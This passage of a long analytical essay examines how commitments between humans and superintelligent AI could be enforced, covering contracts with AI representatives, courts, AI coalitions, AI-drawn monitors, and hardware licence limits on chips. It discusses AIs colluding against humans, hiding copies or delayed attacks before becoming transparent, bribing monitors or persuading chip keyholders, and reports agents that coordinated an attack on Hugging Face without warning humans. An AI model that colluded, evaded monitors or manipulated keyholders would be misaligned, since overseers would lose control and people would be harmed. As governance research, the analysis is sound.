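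Legislators may not grant such rights before they are needed. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a way to manage without them, which came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. A company that wants safe and useful work from an AI signs a contract with a person the AI trusts. She agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the company, and the company agrees to pay her if the AI behaves well for a fixed period, such as 2026 to 2028, and would spend the money acceptably. She also promises the AI to spend the money as it asks. If the company does not pay what it owes, she can sue it like anyone else.

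No court would enforce her promise to the AI, so the AI has to trust her. Nardo suggests that an AI could spread the risk by making such arrangements with several people in different countries. Commenting on the proposal, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had helped write a similar plan, suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent AIs' interests. The law could bind the trustees to that purpose, though he expects this to be difficult.

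An AI would also have trouble checking that the contract existed, because the company controls much of what the AI sees and could show it a forgery. Nardo thinks an AI that could browse the internet and hold video calls would be harder for a company to fool. Such an AI would also be harder for humans to monitor. The company might also go bankrupt, or persuade the AI's representative to accept a small settlement. To protect against this, another commenter proposes that the company give the money in advance to an independent agent, who would release it once the AI had met the conditions. This resembles Hurwicz's devices that need no guard, since the company could not refuse to pay later. But it works only for things that somebody can hold in advance, and the company would still control whether the AI continued to exist or was retrained.

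Nardo intends the scheme for AIs that cannot yet overpower humanity, roughly one or two generations beyond the systems of 2025. A much stronger AI could gain more by breaking the agreement than any company could offer.

### Judges who belong to one side

Locke thought it unreasonable for people to be judges in their own cases, and every court that might hear an AI's claim would be a human court. Raphael Roche, commenting on Nardo's proposal, argues that an AI would have good reason to doubt the fairness of such courts, whether it sued in its own name or through a human. He adds that people would have less need to fight so many lawsuits over broken contracts if the law enforced promises reliably.

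Nardo's scheme reduces the problem by making the dispute one between two humans. But a judge would still know that the money was meant for an AI, and a legislature that feared AIs could cancel all such contracts. Human courts have sometimes ruled for outsiders against their own side, but they depend on other parts of the state to carry out their rulings. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia defied the ruling, the president did nothing to uphold it, and in 1838 the army forced most of the Cherokee to move west.

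Companies that invest abroad face a milder version of this problem. They often distrust the host country's courts, so they sign contracts that require disputes to go to a panel of three arbitrators, one picked by each side and a third agreed on by both. An AI could choose an arbitrator too, but a human government would still have to enforce the panel's decision. The government might enforce such decisions in ordinary cases to attract business. If its citizens thought that AIs were about to overpower them, it would probably stop, and so would every other government at about the same time.

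Courts may also be too slow. Another commenter, Josh Snider, warns that a dispute might outlast human control over AI, and suggests letting a future superintelligence that shares human values settle it. An AI might find that more credible than a human court, but it would have to trust an enforcer that does not yet exist. Nardo came to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people known for keeping their promises, and little from legal mechanisms.

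### States that come to rely on AI

Even a strong and fair state might not stay that way. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control without any AI attacking them. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, consumers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and people have fewer ways to correct them. States that live on oil money are a partial parallel, since rulers who do not depend on their citizens' taxes can more easily ignore those citizens.

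Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a similar danger: society hands decisions to automated systems that become indispensable and gradually gain real control. But they also advise states to adopt AI weapons and bring AI into military command, because a state that held back would fall behind its rivals. Mazarr likewise wants the United States to keep up in AI. The advice may be sound for a state that fears other states, but following it would make each state more dependent on systems it might one day have to restrain.

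Dependence on AI would weaken enforcement in the way Thompson's sanctions game predicts, by making punishment do more harm than the breach. A government might lose little by shutting down an AI that only translated documents. If the same AI also ran the country's hospitals, tax collection and air defences, a shutdown would probably do more harm than most breaches, and the government would leave them unpunished even if its army were as large as before.

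Greater reliance on AI would also change whose side the state was on. Governments now rely on human voters and taxpayers, so an AI might not trust them. Humans would have the same worry about a government that relied entirely on AI. A state that needed both might have reason to keep both content, and would be closer to a real third party than any state is now. But the argument gives no reason to expect it to stay there, because competition would continue to push it towards greater reliance on AI.

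The evidence for gradual disempowerment consists of theory and historical comparison, and nobody has measured such a loss of control in a state. Governments have regulated industries they depend on, such as banking and electricity, but their regulators can hire people who understand the business as well as its managers do. A regulator of superintelligent AI might need another AI to understand what it was regulating.

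### The position in October 2026

Governments have so far used little of their power over AI developers. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *‘Robust Internal Control’*, 2026). He promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026).

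The United States and China have begun to discuss the same risks. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government's statement calls the talks simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

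An incident channel could help with the problem the RAND exercise exposed. If an AI attacked Chinese networks from American data centres, Beijing could ask Washington about it before retaliating. The channel would make the two governments better monitors, but neither has promised to stop a project or accepted a penalty for failing to. The companies that signed the accord can leave it without breaking any law, and neither the channel nor the accord gives an AI a claim it could enforce.

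## Coalitions of AI systems as enforcers

Governments cannot expect their police, courts and armies to improve as fast as AI does. A coalition of AI systems is the only candidate enforcer that might keep up with the AI it has to restrain, because the chips and methods that made one system more capable could do the same for the others.

Suppose that ten equally strong superintelligent AIs have all accepted a settlement with humans. If one cheated, the other nine would together outrank it and could stop it, even if nothing else were as strong as a superintelligent AI. Humans would then not need a single AI guardian above everyone.

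Nobody outranks the ten together, however, so humans would have no protection if all ten broke the terms at once. The arrangement also depends on no member getting far ahead. If four AIs have strengths of 40, 20, 20 and 20, the three weaker ones have 60 between them and can hold back the strongest. If the strongest doubles to 80 while the others stay the same, they can't. If AI systems sped up AI research tenfold, as Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

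### Hanson's case for law over values

*Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives a reason why AIs might protect humans without caring about them. Hanson wrote it after a workshop where about two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots, a term he uses for AIs of every kind, must have the right values. He thought law was more important.

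He compares choosing future AIs to choosing a country to live in. People who had to move abroad would look for people they knew and liked, cheap goods, and safety from theft and violence, rather than choose by a survey of each country's values. Until AIs are vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be skilled and law-abiding, since such AIs make good trading partners. After that, humans will be more like retirees who have few skills to sell and live on what they own, so they will mainly need neighbours who respect their property. In a rich enough universe, even a modest income would buy a comfortable life.

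As an argument about enforcement, this has three premises and a conclusion.

1. There will be many superintelligent AIs with different goals, and none will be able to overpower the rest.
2. They will need law among themselves, so that they can trade and avoid fighting.
3. They could not deny humans the protection of that law while keeping it for one another.
4. Therefore AIs that want only to protect themselves will also protect humans.

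One reader of the post objected that most fears about AI concern a single system seizing power. He thought a fair market might survive if many AIs competed with one another, but that the law would need effective ways to prevent centralised power. Such a law would help keep the first premise true.

The need for law among AIs is easier to accept, since fighting would waste resources they could all use. But they could also keep the peace by dividing up territory and leaving one another alone. For centuries European states recognised one another's borders while each treated its own subjects much as it pleased. If AIs settled on something similar, each could do what it liked with the humans inside its borders without breaking any rule the others cared about.

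Hanson assumes the third premise without defending it. He writes that humans could prosper "if" AIs use the same law among themselves as they use with humans. In his comparison with immigration, he accepts that natives might reasonably worry about newcomers numerous enough to vote out the law under which the natives prosper. AIs that wrote and enforced the law would have at least that much power over it.

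### Whether AIs could leave humans out

Human legal systems have often protected some people and not others. Athenian courts settled disputes between citizens who owned slaves, and courts in the American South before 1865 enforced contracts for the sale of people. Both systems lasted for generations, so the strong can keep a law among themselves without extending its protection to everyone.

People also draw such lines readily. When Hanson asked his students what robots they would want, most preferred weak, short-lived ones of low status. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all human privileges. AIs could draw the same line between themselves and humans. The difference is conspicuous enough to serve as a Schelling focal point.

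A defender of Hanson could reply that AIs would hesitate to set a precedent, because an AI that helps to rob humans may later be robbed by the other AIs. In a hypothetical example, humans own 10 per cent of everything and ten equally strong AIs own 9 per cent each. If the AIs seize the humans' share and divide it equally, each will have 10 per cent. But if the seizure creates a risk that the others will later take everything an AI owns, the AI does better to leave humans alone once that risk exceeds one in ten, because at that level of risk a 10 per cent share is worth only 9 per cent on average.

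In this example the critical risk always equals the humans' share of total wealth, however many AIs there are. If humans owned only 1 per cent, a 1 per cent risk would be enough to protect them. That favours Hanson's picture, in which humans are like retirees with a small income in a vast economy and their property is hardly worth taking.

The risk to AIs from such a precedent may still be close to zero, because a rule that protects every AI and no human leaves little doubt that no AI would be next. The most powerful AIs would also have the least to fear from it, and they might be strong enough to act without the others. Humans would be safer if the line between humans and AIs were blurred, for example by companies that both owned together, or by less capable AIs that resembled humans more than they resembled the strongest AIs. AIs near the line would then have a reason to defend the humans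 on the other side.

Rivalry gives AIs another reason to protect humans. An AI that seized the humans' tenth would go from 9 per cent to 19, and the other nine would want to prevent that even if they cared nothing for humans. Rival powers have sometimes preserved a weak country for this reason, but they have also divided one among themselves. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria, wary of one another, agreed on shares of Polish territory that kept the balance of power between them, and by 1795 they had taken the rest of the country.

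Retirees also have protections that humans might lack. They vote, they have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire, whereas no AI expects to become human.

### Twenty-five barons against their king

In June 1215, a group of powerful men bound one of their own when King John of England agreed at Runnymede to the limits on his power that became known as Magna Carta. In Magna Carta 800th's *The 25 Barons of Magna Carta*, the historian Nigel Saul explains that the barons who opposed John expected him to go back on his word as soon as he left. They added clause 61, which let them choose 25 barons to enforce the charter.

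Under the clause, anyone with a complaint against King John or his officials could take it to any four of the 25 barons. John agreed that if he did not put the matter right within forty days, all 25 could use armed force to seize his castles, lands and possessions until he did. The barons adapted this from distraint, the legal process by which creditors collected debts.

The barons came from the same small ruling class as the king. They owned castles and commanded soldiers, so together they could fight him, which the peasants could not do. The clause also told them when to act, which addresses the coordination problem in Weingast's model. A coalition of AIs would similarly need an agreed way to report a breach, time for the offender to correct it, and a response that stopped once the offender had made amends.

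Clause 61 of Magna Carta failed almost immediately. According to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, neither side kept its commitments, Pope Innocent III annulled the charter within three months, and civil war followed. After King John died in 1216, the regents for his young son reissued the charter without the clause.

Saul's description of the 25 suggests one reason for the failure. Most were hard-line opponents of the king, and none was a churchman, not even the Bishop of Hereford, who had long been hostile to John. Their main duties were to be military, and the only penalty they could impose was close to war. John therefore had little reason to regard them as judges. An AI accused of a breach would have similar grounds to doubt its accusers if they stood to gain from seizing its property.

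The charter itself survived. Henry III reissued it in 1225 in return for a tax, and Parliament and the courts came to apply it. Later kings needed money that their subjects could withhold, which put more regular pressure on them than 25 armed opponents could. As with the medieval merchants, the pressure worked because the ruler wanted something from his subjects.

Magna Carta is also a small test of whether the strong will share their law with the weak. Clause 60 required everyone in the kingdom, clergy and laity, to grant their own men the customs and liberties that the king had granted to his. The Magna Carta Project, a scholarly study of the charter, notes that an earlier draft known as the Unknown Charter did not include this requirement. This may mean that the barons who wrote it did not then want to give those beneath them the rights they were demanding for themselves.

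The king stood to gain from clause 60 of Magna Carta, because it held every lord with free tenants to the rules that the barons had imposed on the king. Similarly, an AI that had to respect human property might insist that its rivals respect it too. But much of the English peasantry was unfree and had little claim to these liberties. One charter cannot settle how AIs would behave, but it fits neither Hanson's hope that a law among the strong covers everyone nor the fear that it covers only the strong.

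### Rivals that humans could flee to

AIs might also restrain one another without agreeing to anything. In one of Thompson's models, several equally strong AIs each control an area, and none can rob humans in a rival's area. No government is strong enough to punish the AIs. Each year, an AI can steal all the zinc that humans in its area produce, or take only part of it. Humans can respond by moving part of their production to a rival that takes less. If the AI ever steals everything, they move away and never come back.

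The AI skims under the same condition, rearranged, that made the lone AI in Thompson's other model choose taxation:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is still what the AI gets by stealing everything, and δ still measures its patience. T is now its yearly income from skimming, and s is what it gets each year once humans have moved away.

Suppose S is 100, T is 60 and s is 30. If the AI steals, it gains an extra 40 this year but loses 30 in every later year, so it skims instead of stealing if δ is at least 0.57. If s is 55, it loses only 5 in each later year, and δ must reach 0.89 for it to skim. If s were 60, it would lose nothing later and would always steal. The protection therefore depends on how much humans can take with them. They could move skills and some machinery, but not mines, farmland or sunlight.

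For competition to help, humans also need a rival AI they can move to that would take less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it had little use for zinc or was more benevolent. Competition would then reduce the theft but not end it, because in this model an AI always gains more by skimming than by trading, so it does not pay humans for what it takes.

Thompson points out that this solution fails if the AIs collude or if one becomes far stronger than the rest. Colluding AIs have their own commitment problem, much like the German towns whose embargo Bremen refused to join. In an invented extension, two AIs that each skim 60 a year agree to raise this to 80. One of them could secretly take slightly less than 80, attract the other's humans, and get nearly 160 for a year. The other would then respond, and both would return to 60 a year. The agreement holds if each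 AI values next year's income at least 80 per cent as much as this year's.

An AI with a δ of 0.7 would skim in the first example and be too impatient to keep the cartel going. One with a δ of 0.9 would be patient enough to refrain from skimming and to keep the cartel going. Thompson counts an AI's patience in humans' favour, but patience also makes it easier for AIs to collude. Humans would still keep something at the higher rate, so they would get a worse bargain but would not be massacred.

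There is also a limit to how much humans can gain from competition between AIs. In Mohseni's model, rival AIs that bid for human partners will offer a share of resources no larger than the share of output that human cooperation adds. If humans add 5 per cent, they can get at most 5 per cent, however many AIs are bidding. Competition affects how much AIs offer for human cooperation, but it does not create demand for it. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, so many systems could amount to very few rivals.

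### Monitors drawn from the AIs they watch

Competition may also change which AIs exist. An AI that leaves resources to humans has fewer left for copying itself than one that keeps everything. In Mohseni's model of this competition, aligned AIs leave humans a share x of their resources, misaligned AIs leave them nothing, and each variant spreads in proportion to what it keeps.

Sanctions can give aligned AIs the advantage. Suppose monitors detect a misaligned AI with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. The sanction could also be a developer retiring the system or its customers leaving. A misaligned AI loses a fraction σq of its resources on average, so it spreads only if σq is less than x, the share aligned AIs give humans. If that share is a tenth and monitors remove half of an offender's resources, they must catch at least one offender in five to stop misaligned AIs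 from spreading.

Mohseni then supposes that the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, and that only the aligned ones detect anything. As misaligned AIs spread, fewer of the monitors do their job. If z is the share of AIs that are misaligned, the chance of detection falls to q(1 − z), and the two variants do equally well when

z = 1 − x/(σq)

With x at 0.1, σ at 0.5 and q at 0.8, this tipping point is 75 per cent.

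| Misaligned AIs in the population | Chance of detection | What a misaligned AI keeps on average | What an aligned AI keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| 75% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 8% | 96% | 90% |

Below the tipping point, misaligned AIs die out, and above it they take over. If the monitors start with a detection rate of 25 per cent instead of 80, the tipping point is 20 per cent. If detection gets worse as AIs become more capable, as Mohseni suspects, the tipping point will fall over time.

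He recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. Outside monitors who caught one offender in four would keep misaligned AIs from spreading no matter how common those AIs were, because the monitors' detection rate would not fall as the population changed. If the monitors came from the AI population instead, they could start out equally good but would fail once more than a fifth of that population was misaligned. But outside monitors would have to be humans or a different kind of AI, and a superintelligence might hide from either well enough to push their detection rate below the one in five needed to stop the spread.

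If most of the AIs in use were copies of a few models, a single flaw in training could push the population past its tipping point of 75 per cent in one update rather than gradually.

In Mohseni's model, misaligned monitors never report anyone, whereas Hanson argues that selfish AIs would uphold the law because they need it themselves. The tipping point in the example depends on monitors never reporting. It would disappear if misaligned monitors caught at least one offender in five, because offenders would then lose at least a tenth of their resources on average, even in a wholly misaligned population.

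Humans might get selfish AIs to report offenders by paying them a reward. But an AI that stood to lose half its resources would pay a monitor up to that amount to keep quiet. The reward would have to match everything the coalition confiscated, or the monitors could end up taking bribes like the agency in Hurwicz's lecture.

A few generous AIs would not be enough either. Mohseni shows that when several AIs care somewhat about humans, each would rather another supported them. Those that do support humans also grow more slowly. If any AI with resources cares too little, the humans' share eventually falls to or below the level they need to be as well off as before AI. All these results are theorems about simplified models, which assume that AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Developers could break that link while still in charge by choosing which systems to copy.

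### Whether AIs could bind one another

AI systems would need to trust one another's promises whether they formed a coalition to punish cheats or a cartel to rob humans. Programs such as FairBot show that software can cooperate when each program can inspect the other's code. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, uses theory and analogy to examine whether advanced AIs could do something similar in practice.

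Developers have made progress in AI by training large systems whose workings are hard to follow, whereas early writers on AI safety often expected advanced AIs to have elegant designs that another AI could read. Leskelä suggests that separately trained AIs might even be worse than humans at judging one another's honesty, because humans' shared evolutionary history adapted them to cooperate. AIs might later redesign themselves to be easier to read. In that case, early superintelligences would be poor at making commitments and their successors would be much better at it.

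Redesign would leave a loophole. An AI could, for example, hide a copy of itself or set up a delayed attack before rebuilding itself as a transparent and honest system. An inspector who then read every part of the rebuilt system would find nothing wrong.

AIs might also jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them. Its only goal would be to check whether each AI's intentions matched its promises. All the AIs would monitor its construction, so none could easily bias it. Unlike a court, it would not punish anyone. But it would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the AIs it examined, and the resources this took might exceed what they gained from trusting one another.

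The arbitrator might need an enormous advantage over the AIs it judges. Leskelä notes that researchers still mostly cannot explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 nerve cells, even though they have billions of nerve cells themselves and have mapped the worm's connections. She thinks an arbitrator would have to rely partly on an AI's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. A system that powerful could in effect become a single guardian.

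An easier method uses trust that already exists. Suppose system A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history together. B can then vouch for each to the other. Humans might join such a network through an AI they had good reason to trust, which could inspect the others for them. If humans were right about their own AI nine times in ten, and it was right about another AI nine times in ten, both judgements would be right about 81 per cent of the time. But humans would still face the original problem of knowing whether their own AI is aligned, and if they trusted it wrongly, it could mislead them about all the others.

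Reputation works less well. AIs that plan for the very long term could all behave honestly while little was at stake, whatever they intended to do later. As the stakes rose, one might become able to wipe out the others and would then face the same temptation as Fearon's gunslingers.

Leskelä concludes that AIs will probably find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because verifying a commitment usually requires the other party's help, and nobody wants to help verify a threat against itself. A coalition could partly avoid this problem if its members all accepted the penalties in advance, before knowing who would break the terms. Simple automatic devices could also make threats believable, but they cannot represent a complicated agreement.

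She mostly leaves aside whether AIs could make credible commitments to humans, which is the largest gap for a settlement. AIs able to read one another could form a reliable pact that named its members exactly, with no need for a general law that might happen to cover humans. This would make it easier to leave humans out, and humans could not check whether the pact included them or whether its members meant to keep it.

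### Whether today's agents collude

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents the company had meant to isolate found a way to communicate during a security test in July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work and developed rules for coordinating it.

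The agents therefore kept rules among themselves while ignoring an outsider's rights, a combination that must be impossible for Hanson's argument to work. They did little to check one another. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part after judging the activity malicious. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online guide to the events, three agents considered warning humans, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them tried. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

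These agents ran on a handful of models from one company. Many had impossible tasks and wanted the same workaround, so none had much to gain by exposing another. The incident shows that similar AIs with a shared interest can collude without being told to. It did not test how Thompson's competing AIs or Hanson's law-abiding ones would treat one another, since those would have different owners and opposed goals.

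The investigation also shows how hard it is to find monitors from outside. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

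## Hardware limits as enforcers

An enforcer built into AI chips would not depend on anyone reading the AI's transcripts. A chip that stops computing when its licence runs out does so regardless of what the AI running on it intends. Such a licence check is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a part of a chip or data centre that reports on how people use it or limits what it can do.

A physical limit, such as a hardware lock, is an enforcer but not a guarantor, because it cannot make promises. Walter's guarantors needed their own reasons to keep their word and had to be willing to fight, but a lock needs neither. Nobody can bribe or frighten it, and it does not weigh the consequences of acting, so Ellsberg's doubt about threats that harm whoever carries them out does not apply. But people design the lock, hold its keys and maintain it, and anyone who can influence those people may be able to open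 it.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, many of its nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, but Moscow kept the codes for launching the long-range missiles. Ukrainian factories had built some of those missiles, so Ukraine's engineers might eventually have replaced the controls. Instead, by 1996 Ukraine had sent the warheads to Russia in return for compensation and written assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. Russia broke those assurances in 2014. The controls lasted until the warheads were gone, but they served Russia, which held the codes.

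### The main designs

The simplest designs check where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but large-scale smuggling undermines the restrictions, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips could also stop working if they cannot confirm that they are near trusted landmarks.

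An operating licence makes a chip depend on regular permission to run. In the version described in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington research institute CNAS, a security module on the chip blocks it from running unless the manufacturer or a regulator has recently renewed a licence key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out a minimal design that a manufacturer could deliver by updating the chip's firmware, its built-in software. It estimates that existing chips with certain common security features could support this within a year. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a sophisticated physical attack might defeat a firmware design at a single point. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each future chip, each of which would check the licence separately.

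Licences have an advantage over the tripwires described earlier because humans would only have to stop renewing the licences, rather than detect a breach or get a shutdown command through to the chips. Each chip would then run until its licence expired. If licences last 90 days and their expiry dates are spread evenly, half of the chips will still be running 45 days after renewals stop. Daily licences would cut the delay to a day, but a failure at the licensing office could then halt every chip just as quickly.

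Metering measures how much computation goes into a model. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips attach signed receipts to their intermediate results, so that the owner can add them up and show that a model took less than an agreed amount, without revealing the exact figure. Receipts can also help to limit how large a secret training run could be. If a data centre can do 100 units of computation a month, and its receipts account for 70 units spent on serving customers and 25 on weather simulations, a secret training run there can have used no more than 5. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a report based on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, also lists the amount of computation among the facts that hardware could report.

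Another approach limits how chips may be linked. Companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a chip that could exchange data quickly with only a few others would be of little use for this training, though it could still do smaller jobs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes among the possible methods encrypted cluster formation, in which chips would form a group over encrypted links. A cap on group size could also serve as a fallback when a licence expired. The chips would drop to small-scale work instead of shutting down, and some kinds of work could remain permitted regardless, so a refusal to renew would do less harm to hospitals and other users.

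The most ambitious design can combine all these functions. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second chip with access to all the data and instructions going in and out. It could block any job that broke a set of rules, for example by requiring models above a certain size to include particular safety features. It would also block the AI chip unless it received regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside, and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disabled the chip. The rules could be set by the owner alone or by a group of states jointly. Everyone concerned could inspect the published design.

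Related technology is already in use for other purposes. CNAS notes that on-chip mechanisms stop people installing unauthorised apps on iPhones and let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some companies also use such mechanisms to license hardware. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security built a demonstration in which the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a Wired article excerpted by CNAS (2024). But most commercial versions are not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop versions that are.

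| Design | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Show roughly where a chip is | Working prototypes, according to campaigners |
| Operating licence | Stop a chip when its licence expires | In commercial use on some hardware, with published designs for AI chips |
| Metering | Report how much computation a job used | Proposed, building on existing security features |
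| Limit on linking | Cap how many chips can work together | Proposed |
| Guarantee processor | Check jobs against rules and block breaches | Proposed, with related parts in use |

### What the chip-security bills would require

The US House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, ten months after its introduction. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require ways of verifying where exported AI chips are, and would make manufacturers report credible signs of smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The department could choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic audits.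 Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do.

Companies and legislators have disagreed about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chip designer Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said to him that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips.

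In mid-November 2026 the bill was still not law. Legislators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and Rehman expected the final text in December. In May the Senate passed a separate measure, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, and sent it to the House. It would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from smugglers, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would not require any change to the chips.

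Neither bill would limit what an AI does. The Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad, so it would not affect a system running in a data centre in Virginia. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington research institute, describes a draft of the bill that avoided mandatory kill switches and postponed stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. The Act's monitoring would target smugglers and rival states, but it could help a later settlement with an AI by giving manufacturers practice in building such functions and regulators practice in running them.

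### How strong a limit is against a superintelligence

A hardware limit outranks a superintelligent AI only in the sense that it can block the AI at one point. It can hold while the AI needs the restricted chips, cannot make its own, and cannot win over the people who control access to them.

The AI's need for the chips could shrink as better algorithms let it do more with less computation. It might also use chips with no built-in limit. Petrie and colleagues accept that their design would probably govern only the AI development that uses the most computation, because determined groups would always find some unregulated chips. If every new chip carried a limit from today and the world's stock of AI chips doubled each year, seven in eight chips would have the limit after three years. The remaining eighth, if still working, would equal today's entire stock.

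The supply of new chips is easier to control for now. According to CNAS, the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips lies within a few allied countries, notably Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. But Petrie and colleagues warn that any state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing ordinary ones again, and an AI that controlled a chip factory could do the same. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models when rival states would choose to stay. In the model, the agreement holds if leaving gives a state at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, racing carries at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and winning is less than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. These conditions would not reassure humans facing a superintelligence that was nearly certain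 to win once it had its own factories.

The keyholders may be the weakest point. An AI might bribe, deceive or threaten them, or persuade them that it deserved its licence. Dividing the keys would help, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that hardware could require several parties to jointly authorise the use of chips. If five of seven holders had to agree, and the AI had a 10 per cent chance of winning over each, it would win over enough of them about once in 5,700 attempts. If it had a 50 per cent chance with each, it would succeed more than one time in five. Both figures assume that each holder decides independently, but an argument that persuades one may persuade the rest. Thousands of security blocks on the chip would not help, because a corrupt licence with genuine signatures would satisfy all of them.

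Licensing also brings back the problem that a lock seemed to avoid, because people decide whether to renew the chip's licence. A government that relied on the AI would be as reluctant to let a licence lapse as to order a shutdown. Humans could make renewal automatic as long as certain measurements stayed within bounds, but a chip can measure only some of what matters. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that searches a computer system for weaknesses, where the computation may look the same whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

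Maintenance could give an AI another way in. Petrie and colleagues expect that the checks will need constant adjustment as AI changes, and suggest that AI systems could write much of the software while other AI systems look for flaws in it. This may work with systems that humans can trust or verify. But if a superintelligence wrote the updates, it would be designing its own restraints, and the keyholders would be signing changes they could not judge. Petrie and colleagues' physical standard, an enclosure that withstands attacks by highly motivated states, might also be too weak to stop a superintelligence. Their case rests on engineering judgement, and nobody can test the hardware against a superintelligence until one exists.

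### Whose leverage it would be

A hardware limit that works gives whoever controls it leverage over the AI, and they may not share the benefit. Mohseni applies this to proposals for governing AI through chips and data centres. In one example he computed, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for humans, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI could produce more than about 92 per cent as much on its own as it can with the elite.

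The rest of the population needs the AI's goodwill much sooner than the elite does. On Mohseni's scale of alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, they need the AI to be at 0.81 when it could produce half as much without humans as with them, and at 0.96 when it could produce nine-tenths as much. The two groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the population bargain from a weaker position and would lose 80 per cent of their earlier welfare if talks failed, while the elite would lose 20 per cent. If they had the elite's advantages, they would need no goodwill at the halfway point.

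A hardware limit could therefore work perfectly while protecting only a chip company or a single government. The AI might offer new medicines, weapons or help in winning elections in exchange for its licences, and the keyholders might see no reason to ask for anything on behalf of people elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computation could invite serious abuse. They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, which would make it harder for any one of them to use the rules for its own ends. Those states could still agree on terms that benefited only themselves.

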